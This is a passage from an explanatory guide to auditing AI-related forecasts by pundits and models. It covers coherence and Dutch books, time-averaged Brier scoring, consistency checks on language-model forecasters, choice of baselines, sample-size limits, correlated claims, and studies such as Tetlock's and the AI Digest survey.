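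De Finetti also made the argument in terms of betting. Suppose the sample pundit treats the two probabilities as fair prices, paying 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI shares crash and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they rise. A bookmaker can sell the pundit both tickets for $1.50. At most one will pay out, so the pundit loses at least 50 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) sets out de Finetti's two tests of coherence. Coherent forecasts must not lead to a sure loss in bets, and no rival forecasts may beat them under the Brier score in every outcome. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that a Dutch book exists exactly when someone's beliefs are incoherent.

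Few pundits would agree to these bets, but readers who act on their forecasts make similar ones. An investor who believed the 80% forecast would sell AI shares, and one who believed the 70% forecast would probably buy them.

### Telling real contradictions from apparent ones

The auditor should write resolution criteria for both statements, then try to describe a course of events in which both come true. If no such course of events is possible, and the pundit made both statements without qualification on the same date, the statements contradict each other.

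When the pundit gave probabilities, the auditor has to check those too. "A 30% chance of a crash and a 60% chance of a rise" is coherent even though only one can happen. Two forecasts that can both come true may still have incoherent probabilities, as with the narrower and broader falls in share prices.

When forecasts use hedged words, the auditor should call a pair contradictory only if it is contradictory on every common reading of those words. In Kucharski's quiz, most people took "likely" to mean between 60% and 85%. If a crash and a rise are both "likely", their probabilities therefore add up to at least 120%. Readings of "may" ranged from 20% to 60%, so saying that shares may crash and may also rise is vague but not necessarily incoherent.

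Many pairs of statements sound contradictory but are not. These examples are invented:

| Kind of pair | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction on the same date | "A crash this year is 80% likely" and "A rise this year is 70% likely" | Score both and mark them as a pair |
| Change of mind | 80% in January, 20% in July | Score each for the time it stood |
| Different time spans | "AI shares will fall this year" and "They will be far higher in 2035" | Score each at its own deadline |
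| Conditional forecasts | "If interest rates rise, AI shares will crash. If not, they will rise" | Score only the one whose condition is met |
| Scenarios | "Here is how the boom could continue, and here is how it could end" | Score the probabilities as one set, or mark as not scorable if there are none |
| Claims about different things | "AI is overhyped" and "AI is dangerous" | Score separately, if each is definite enough |

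Forecasts with different deadlines can still contradict each other. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 is being inconsistent, because if AGI arrives by 2028, it has also arrived by 2030.

Conditional forecasts also limit which unconditional forecasts a pundit can coherently make. Suppose a pundit gives AI shares an 80% chance of crashing if interest rates rise and a 70% chance of going up if they don't, and thinks there is a 30% chance that rates will rise. Higher rates contribute 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the overall chance of a crash. Without higher rates, the chance of a crash is at most 30%, which adds at most 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The overall chance must therefore be between 24% and 45%. If the same pundit tells an interviewer that a crash is 60% likely, the forecasts contradict each other, even though no two of them are opposites.

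A pundit who describes a boom, a stagnation and a crash, without saying how likely each is, will have described something close to what happens. These scenarios can be useful for planning, but a scorer should not count the matching one as a hit.

If the pundit gives the three scenarios probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the auditor can add up the squared errors for all three. If the 20% scenario, a crash, happens, the total is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.98. Giving each scenario a one-in-three chance would have produced a smaller error of 0.67. The probabilities must cover every possible outcome, so a pundit whose scenarios leave some out needs to add a "something else" category.

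### Scoring changes of mind

People should change their forecasts when they learn something new, and a scoring method that penalized every change would reward stubbornness. But the new forecast must replace the old one. A pundit who warns in January that shares will crash, then switches in July to predicting a boom, can't take credit for the January warning when shares crash in December.

Scoring only the last version of a forecast that changed is simple and rewards learning, but it is easy to exploit. Suppose a pundit says all year that a crash is 80% likely, then lowers the figure to 1% on 31 December, when there is still no sign of one. The final forecast scores 0.0001, which is almost perfect, even though the pundit spent the year getting attention for an alarming prediction.

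Averaging over time is better. The auditor treats each forecast as standing until the pundit replaces it, scores it for every day it stood, and averages the daily scores. The pundit who switched on the last day then scores about 0.64, because the 80% forecast stood for 364 of the 365 days.

A pundit who spends the first half of the year giving a crash an 80% chance and the second half giving it 20% gets an average Brier score of 0.34 whether or not there is a crash. A pundit who gives both the crash and its opposite an 80% chance gets the same score. One question can't show whether a reversal came from new evidence or from indecision, but many questions can, because the later forecasts of someone who responds well to evidence will be closer to the outcomes than the earlier ones.

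Pundits can also game time-averaging. One who first comments in November, when the answer is almost clear, is scored only on the easy days. Comparing each pundit with a baseline over the same days corrects for this.

A less obvious problem arises when a question closes early because the event has happened. Suppose a pundit believes that a major AI company has a 20% chance of going bankrupt at the end of June, a 20% chance of doing so at the end of December, and a 60% chance of surviving the year. The honest forecast in January is 40%. If the company fails in June, the January forecast makes up the whole average, but otherwise it makes up only half. A January forecast of q therefore adds an expected penalty of

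0.2(1 − q)² + ½ × 0.2(1 − q)² + ½ × 0.6q² = 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

This is lowest at q = 50%, so the pundit expects to do best by exaggerating the risk. The auditor can prevent this by always dividing by the full year and counting the days after an early bankruptcy as zero error. The January forecast then has the same weight in every outcome, so 40% is again the best answer.

For a plain hit rate, the auditor should use the earliest version of the forecast, as with repeated claims.

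#### Changes that are too predictable

The way a forecaster's probabilities change can reveal a problem before the outcome is known. A forecaster who expects to give an event a 70% chance next month should already give it 70%, unless there is also a matching chance of moving the other way. So the average change in a rational forecaster's probability, given where it started, should be zero. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

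*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a language model's starting belief predicts the way that belief changes during reasoning. Another model estimated how strongly each model held a belief at the start and end of its reasoning. The score is positive if forecasts that start high tend to rise and those that start low tend to fall. The researchers called this pattern "belief entrenchment" and found it across many models and subjects. On questions with known answers, it was associated with less accurate forecasts.

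An auditor could apply the same measure to a pundit with enough recorded changes of forecast. Someone who keeps switching between 80% and 20% would get a strongly negative score, because every high forecast is followed by a fall and every low one by a rise. The measure has to include cases where the event happened. An honest probability of bankruptcy by December usually drifts down as months pass without one, and that drift would look suspiciously predictable to someone who studied only companies that survived.

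### Real statements that seem to conflict

#### Huang on China

On 5 November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race". Later that day he told Axios that "China is nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital for America to win. A week earlier, as Axios reported in *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), he had said at a conference in Washington that America could lose the race but that "we are well ahead today".

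Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, called the second statement of 5 November a walk-back and noted that Huang might have a vested interest, since he had cited export restrictions, which keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, among the reasons for China's advantage. But his statements don't fail the test, because a country can be slightly behind today and win later. Only the first statement is a forecast. The other two, "well ahead" and "nanoseconds behind", are hard to reconcile, but they describe the present, so an auditor couldn't score them as predictions.

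The forecast has no deadline and no definition of winning. Huang had also called the competition an "infinite race" that April, which makes it hard to say when anyone could win. The auditor should mark the forecast as not scorable and record the same-day clarification next to it. If China does take the lead, people will probably cite the November quotation as a successful prediction, and they should include the clarification.

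#### Altman and Taylor on the AI bubble

In August 2025 Sam Altman told reporters that in his opinion "investors as a whole are overexcited about AI". He also said that AI was "the most important thing to happen in a very long time" (Fortune, 2025). The following month OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said that AI would transform the economy and was also in a bubble, adding that "both are absolutely true at the same time" (Fortune, 2025).

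Altman's claims that AI is in a bubble and that AI is very important can both be true, because the first is about the price of AI companies and the second is about the technology. He compared AI to the dotcom bubble of the 1990s, when investors overpaid for internet companies and the internet still turned out to be very important.

Still, an admirer could quote one half after a crash and the other after a boom. Neither man said when the bubble would burst, so a crash would not make these remarks hits. Taylor's forecast that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money" is also nearly certain to come true in an industry with so many start-ups.

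#### Marcus on weak but dangerous AI

In March 2023 Gary Marcus repeated his view that large language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, while warning that AI could do terrible harm. He had also signed an open letter expressing concern about AI. Some people were surprised and speculated on Twitter about what he really believed.

Marcus replied that his beliefs had not changed. He explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that "you don't have to be superintelligent to create serious problems". He was worried about widely used, unreliable AI with access to other software, and about criminals using AI for fraud or propaganda. The damage a system can do depends on what it has access to as well as how intelligent it is, so the two views are compatible. They would conflict only if he had also argued that nothing short of AGI could be dangerous.

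Marcus mentioned a 1% chance of catastrophe on Twitter but later wrote that the number "was just a thought experiment", so an auditor should not score it.

None of these examples is a contradiction like the one in the sample ledger. A real contradiction needs two definite forecasts about the same thing, and pundits seldom make forecasts that definite. Critics who call these examples contradictions make the same kind of mistake as admirers who count vague remarks as hits.

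### Finding contradictions before the outcome

An auditor can check for contradictions on the day a pundit makes the forecasts, years before the deadline. Researchers have developed this check furthest for language models, which can answer hundreds of related questions, each without access to the earlier answers.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested two OpenAI models on 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants. They used four checks:

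- **Negation:** the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%.
- **Paraphrasing:** the same question in different words should get the same answer.
- **Monotonicity:** some quantities can move only one way, so a forecast of the number of people who will have climbed Everest can't be lower for 2032 than for 2028.
- **Bayes' rule:** the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, should equal the chance of B given A, times the chance of A.

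Each violation was scored from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as strong. For negation, a violation was strong if the probabilities that an event would and would not happen added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
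| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The researchers repeated identical questions and found that chance variation in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrasing violations. They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so fixing one kind of contradiction did not make the model coherent in general.

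#### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, expanded the method to ten checks and measured each violation as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event given probability a and its opposite given probability b, this is

−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

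in a simulated market with a $1 subsidy. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. A pundit who gave both an event and its opposite an 80% chance would score about 0.45.

The formula gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, and probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, so both pairs miss 100% by ten points. But the first pair gives a guaranteed profit of 0.057, nearly six times as large as the second pair's.

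OpenAI's o1-mini, which was among the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. Models with fewer contradictions generally had better Brier scores, but the strength of the relationship depended heavily on the check. For a check involving conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models that did better on negation tended to forecast worse.

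A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrasing checks without knowing anything. The conditional check is harder to pass this way because the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance that both happen, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check was a better guide to accuracy. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't mean that removing contradictions improves forecasts.

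Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts so that they contradicted each other less. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

#### What later research found

Training a model to forecast can also make it more consistent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. The model's long-term predictions became much more consistent, and its accuracy and calibration improved.

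Measured inconsistency also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an average negation violation of 0.293 for the model Qwen3.8-27B when the researchers read the probability from the first word of its answer, and 0.122 when they asked it to state a number. A specialised model, Jev, scored 0.064, but gave three mutually exclusive options a total probability 0.14 too high. A pundit's contradictions might similarly depend on how an interviewer phrases the questions.

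Newer general models still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it related questions separately. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but were off by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the average squared gap). They then trained a smaller model to revise the related forecasts after reading them together with GPT-5.1's reasoning. This reduced the different kinds of contradiction by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

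Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent ones removed all the contradictions but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. An example from Yuan and colleagues shows why this method is limited. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the adjustment makes the first forecast, which was correct, less accurate. The total squared gap from the true chances still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, as the theorem guarantees, but someone interested only in the first question is worse off. Knowing which of the two numbers to change requires evidence about the election.

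The researchers also asked a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts. It removed every contradiction, but their Brier score got 4% worse.

#### Checking people, and what a pass means

A pundit who is asked a question and its opposite in the same interview will notice, so an auditor should ask the two questions on different occasions or search the pundit's existing record for contradictions. A list of 200 forecasts contains 19,900 possible pairs, but sorting the list by subject first leaves far fewer to compare. A language model can propose likely contradictions for a person to check.

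A contradiction proves that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster is worse than other people. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, sometimes gave very different evaluations of the same chess position after they rotated the board. A forecaster without contradictions can still be wrong. For example, a rival to the sample pundit could have given the crash a 90% chance and the rise a 10% chance. Those probabilities are coherent, but when AI shares rose, they would have scored a total squared error of 1.62, more than twice the sample pundit's 0.73.

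## Comparing with a baseline and allowing for luck

The sample pundit's Brier score of 0.237 was slightly better than saying 50% every time, but nobody who followed AI would have put the chance of a new flagship model at 50%. A Brier score depends on both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the events were, so the auditor needs to compare it with a rival's score on the same questions. With only ten forecasts, luck could also have had a large effect on the score.

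### Choosing the rival

| Baseline | How to set it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of similar past cases in which the event happened | Different ideas of "similar" give different rates |
| No change | The latest known value or situation continues | Too weak where things move fast, as AI test scores do |
| Trend | The recent rate of change continues | A straight line and steady percentage growth soon diverge |
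| Market price | The betting price on the day of the forecast | Few markets cover a pundit's exact claim |
| Crowd | The median of many people's forecasts | The crowd may share a bias |
| Other pundits | Their probabilities for the same event | They seldom answer the same question |

The auditor should choose the baseline before calculating any scores, and build it only from information available on the day of the forecast. Li and colleagues broke this rule by taking their base rate from the outcomes of their own questions.

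Even ten days of extra information can matter. In ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems and people forecast real events. On some questions, contestants see a price from a prediction market or forecasting site, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared that price with the price on the due date for 3,175 settled questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767.

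For AI, the "no change" baseline can depend on the exact day. In December 2024 the best score on FrontierMath, the hard mathematics test, jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. A trend also needs a precise definition. Todd blames some of his low forecasts on misjudging what a steady trend looks like. If scores grow by a constant percentage, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

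AI systems may soon supply the most convenient baseline. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An auditor could ask an AI system for a probability on the day a pundit makes a claim, then store both. This works less well for old claims, because the system may already have information about the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that most claims of AI matching the best humans relied on tests using questions that were already settled, and that live tests had not reliably reproduced those results.

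### The sample pundit's skill score

Suppose that in January of the invented year, a researcher who had never heard of the pundit wrote down a probability for each of the ten events, using base rates, trends and market prices.

| No. | Forecast | Pundit | Baseline | Came true? | Pundit's squared error | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI shares fall 30% | 0.8 | 0.15 | No | 0.64 | 0.0225 |
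| 2 | AI shares rise | 0.7 | 0.65 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.1225 |
| 3 | New flagship model | 0.9 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | Chatbots still make errors | 0.9 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | Bankruptcy | 0.6 | 0.05 | No | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | Benchmark stall | 0.7 | 0.2 | No | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 7 | Benchmark threshold | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 8 | National AI law | 0.6 | 0.1 | No | 0.36 | 0.01 |
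| 9 | Copyright settlement | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 10 | Robotaxis | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| | **Average** | | | | **0.237** | **0.070** |

The skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's:

1 − 0.237 ÷ 0.070 = −2.4

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline scores below 0, with no lower limit. The pundit was right 60% of the time but had more than three times the baseline's average error.

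Most of the pundit's error came from the four misses, which added 1.85 points to the pundit's total and 0.075 to the baseline's. On the six forecasts that came true, the pundit's errors add up to 0.52 and the baseline's to 0.625, so someone who looked only at the hits would conclude that the pundit had beaten the baseline.

The result depends heavily on the choice of rival:

| Baseline | Its Brier score | Pundit's skill score |
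|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 60% for every event, the share that came true | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| A separate probability for each event | 0.070 | −2.4 |

The last baseline is the fairest, because it uses what an ordinary well-informed person could have known about each question. But it also scored better that year than its own probabilities implied. If those probabilities were exactly right, its expected Brier score was 0.141 and the pundit's was 0.268, for a skill score of about −0.9. The skill score is unstable because it divides by the baseline's small Brier score, so an auditor should also report the difference between the two actual Brier scores, which is 0.167 here.

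### Allowing for easy and hard questions

Forecasts 3 and 4 were safe. Without them, the pundit's Brier score worsens from 0.237 to 0.294 and the baseline's from 0.070 to 0.087, while the skill score stays at −2.4. A pundit can therefore improve a Brier score by adding safe forecasts, but they do little for the skill score because the baseline gets them right too.

Forecasting platforms face the same problem when contestants answer different sets of questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses peer scores. A forecaster's peer score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, minus the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, multiplied by 100. The average peer score stays at zero even when a surprising event lowers everyone's accuracy.

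With only two contestants, this becomes a head-to-head score. The sample pundit gave the outcome "no crash" a 20% chance and the baseline gave it 85%, so the pundit's score on that question is 100 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.85) = −145. The average over all ten questions is −40, which means the pundit typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the baseline did.

Peer scores depend on who else takes part, so a mediocre forecaster can do well against weak opponents and a good one can get a negative score against professionals. A forecaster who answers only the few questions where the others are careless will also look better than one who answers everything.

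ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's on each question, so a forecaster who repeats the market price on the due date scores zero. For AI systems that do not see a price, it estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together from everyone's scores, using two-way fixed effects. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus cites, difficulty-adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking of forecasters, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

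Dominus found that when the market's squared error on a question was one unit larger, the average forecaster's was only about two-thirds of a unit larger. Subtracting all of the market's error therefore gives a little too much credit to people who answer hard questions.

Of 527 entries with enough settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, and none did clearly better after allowing for the number of tests. The organisers' own AI models scored 51.5 on the contest's index without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Pundits who disagree with a market should also expect to struggle to beat it, although many of their claims have no market.

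Forecasters scored at different times are also hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Adjusting scores for question difficulty can correct for harder questions, but it can't show how well the same people would forecast today.

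Metaculus gives its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters the same live questions. In results published in December 2026, the professionals beat the AI team by an average of 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

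### How much luck ten forecasts allow

If the sample pundit's forecasts were independent and all had the same chance of success, six hits in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the pundit's long-run hit rate. At a true rate of 26%, the pundit would get six or more hits only 2.5% of the time, and at 88%, six or fewer 2.5% of the time.

To find out how many forecasts would separate a hit rate of 60% from coin-flipping, the auditor has to choose how often to accept a mistaken conclusion. A common choice is a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent forecasts needed is then

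n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The square roots measure how much single results vary at hit rates of 50% and 60%.

| True hit rate | Independent forecasts needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

Halving the gap between a pundit's hit rate and chance roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it. A pundit who made ten scorable forecasts a year would need nearly twenty years to show that a 60% hit rate was better than chance, and most pundits' forecasting would change in that time.

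Comparing squared errors uses more information than counting hits, but luck still matters. The pundit's squared error was on average 0.167 higher than the baseline's. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.253, which divided by √10 gives a standard error of 0.080. For ten observations, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, from −0.014 to 0.348. This interval just includes zero, so ten questions are not quite enough to rule out luck, even though the pundit's Brier score was more than three times the baseline's.

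Metaculus ran this kind of test on AI forecasters in 2024, choosing the method in advance so that nobody could tailor it to the results. One of its AI forecasters ranked 40th among the AI entries but first in head-to-head comparisons with the professionals. The difference was partly due to a question about a music award. The forecaster lost 383 points by giving the eventual winner a 1% chance, while the median AI forecaster gave 62%. The professionals had not answered that question, so it did not count in the head-to-head ranking. The interval for the forecaster's average lead over the professionals ran from −14 to 28 points.

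Picking the best performer from a long list and then judging them on the same record exaggerates their skill, because the best record can be partly luck, as in the mailing fraud. Metaculus avoided this by choosing its team of top AI forecasters on one set of questions and comparing the team with the professionals on another. An editor choosing a columnist could similarly draw up a shortlist using forecasts up to 2025 and judge it on forecasts for 2026.

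### Sixty-three claims that count as two

The calculation of 194 assumes that forecasts are independent, but a pundit with one big idea, such as that the AI boom is a bubble, makes many forecasts that succeed or fail together.

Suppose a pundit makes m such claims, each with variance v, and any two have correlation r. The variance of their total is m × v for the claims themselves plus m × (m − 1) × r × v for the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

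(v ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If m claims were independent, the variance of their average score would be v ÷ m, where v is the variance of a single claim's score. A correlation of r between each pair of claims multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, so the claims carry as much information as m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. For example, 63 claims with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 63 ÷ 32, or about two, independent claims.

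| Correlation between claims | What 63 claims count as | The most that any number of claims could count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

However many claims the pundit adds, they can't be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ r independent forecasts, where r is the correlation between the claims. Even with a correlation of 0.02, the limit is 50, so a pundit who kept applying one idea could never reach the equivalent of 194.

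Nobody can measure r exactly from one person's record. Metaculus instead uses a fixed formula, which gives each of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1). Three related questions together count as 1.5 questions, and sixty-three count as 5.9. When Metaculus repeats a question, it gives the second version a weight of one half, the third one third, and so on.

Metaculus admits that reasonable people may disagree about the weights, and a correlation of 0.5 would give 2 rather than 5.9. But both figures are much closer to the truth than 63. An auditor can group a pundit's forecasts by the idea behind them, report the number of groups beside the number of forecasts, and show the results for two or three plausible correlations.

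### Tetlock's study of experts

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports the best-known comparison of expert forecasts with simple baselines. Over about twenty years, 284 experts made 82,361 forecasts about politics and economics. Tetlock asked for probabilities and chose the questions himself, so the experts could not stick to subjects they felt safe with. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same.

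The simplest baseline gave each answer the same probability, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. The experts did little better than this overall. Other baselines used base rates or extended recent trends. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, summarises Tetlock's findings that simple extrapolation typically beat the experts, who predicted change too often, and that people with extreme views did worse than moderates.

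The more popular experts were more confident but no more accurate. Producers may prefer to invite confident people, so this doesn't prove that fame makes forecasters worse. But it does mean frequent television appearances are no reason to trust a prediction.

Tetlock found that the best predictor of experts' accuracy was how they thought. He borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs applied one theory everywhere and dismissed objections, while foxes combined several sources of evidence and doubted grand theories. The foxes were more accurate in nearly every field. Hedgehogs are also the most likely to make many claims that rest on the same theory, so that sixty-three claims, for example, should count as only two.

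Critics say the comparison with the chimpanzee is unfair to experts. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2007 that Tetlock had left out questions that specialists would have found too easy, and that experts would have easily beaten random guessing on those. He also pointed out that the experts did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Both are good arguments against the popular conclusion that expertise is worthless. They are a weaker defense against the comparison with extrapolation, because a "no change" rule would also have answered most of the easy questions correctly.

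Some experts in the study excused a failed prediction by saying that it had nearly come true or was only early. Others said they had deliberately exaggerated a risk because missing it would have been worse. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defences, which narrowed the gap between foxes and hedgehogs but did not close it.

### The Hamilton College study

Tetlock's experts answered set questions, whereas Donaldson and four fellow students at Hamilton College studied predictions that 26 American columnists, politicians and television commentators had made of their own accord between September 2007 and December 2008. They drew most of the names at random from lists of widely read columnists and frequent guests on Sunday talk shows. They examined 20 randomly chosen columns by each columnist and all of each guest's appearances, or a random 20 if the guest had made more than 20.

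The students found 472 predictions. They rated the wording of each from 1, "will not happen", to 5, "will absolutely happen", with 3 for a hedge, and rated whether the event happened on another five-point scale. They compared each person with a coin flip. Six people did significantly better, including the economist Paul Krugman and the politician Nancy Pelosi. Four did significantly worse, and the other 16 did not differ significantly from a coin flip.

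The large middle group is to be expected with so few predictions. People made 18 on average, and someone with 18 predictions needs at least 14 correct to be significantly better than a coin flip at the usual 5% level. Someone with a true hit rate of 60% would usually fall short.

If all 26 had been guessing, only one or two would have differed significantly from a coin flip in either direction, but ten did. Some of that may be skill. But many of the predictions concerned the 2008 elections, in which the Democrats won the presidency and gained seats in Congress, so anyone who generally expected Democrats to win would have scored several hits from that one belief. Liberals did better than conservatives even after the students removed the questions about the presidential and congressional elections, but the students called that result tentative because it might not hold in another election season.

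A coin toss is also a poor baseline when people choose what to predict. Someone who predicts that safe seats will stay safe should be right far more than half the time. The students acknowledged that beating a coin toss was a low standard. An opinion poll or market price from the day of each prediction would have been a better baseline.

### Asking everyone the same questions about AI

Surveys about AI avoid much of this difficulty by asking everyone the same questions. The AI Digest survey for 2025 collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction, so they were not a neutral sample. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened. The last column below adds a comparison with a "no change" baseline.

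| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Which was closer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Forecast |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Forecast, narrowly |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% | Forecast |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Forecast |
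| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Forecast |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Forecast |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | No change |

The forecasters beat a "no change" baseline on everything except public concern, which they expected to rise much more than it did. Their revenue forecasts were far too low. The starting figure they were given was out of date, but the forecasts would still have been too low with the correct one, about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion.

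Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three related questions are weak evidence. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

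Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, overestimated nearly every benchmark score and greatly underestimated revenue. Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence that this was the reverse of the usual view, that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical usefulness. The organisers have repeated the survey for 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that every question is optional. Any pundit could take part, but a fair comparison with other respondents would have to use only the questions that both had answered.

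#### Which way the errors point

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that individual superforecasters and subject experts in the institute's 2022 tournament beat neither a forecast of "no change" nor one of a continued trend on the 38 settled questions. Many of these questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which favors such simple forecasts. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend. A crowd's median is therefore harder for a pundit to beat than a typical member of the crowd.

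The participants underestimated AI progress. On four questions about it, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But the same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they had no general bias against technological progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

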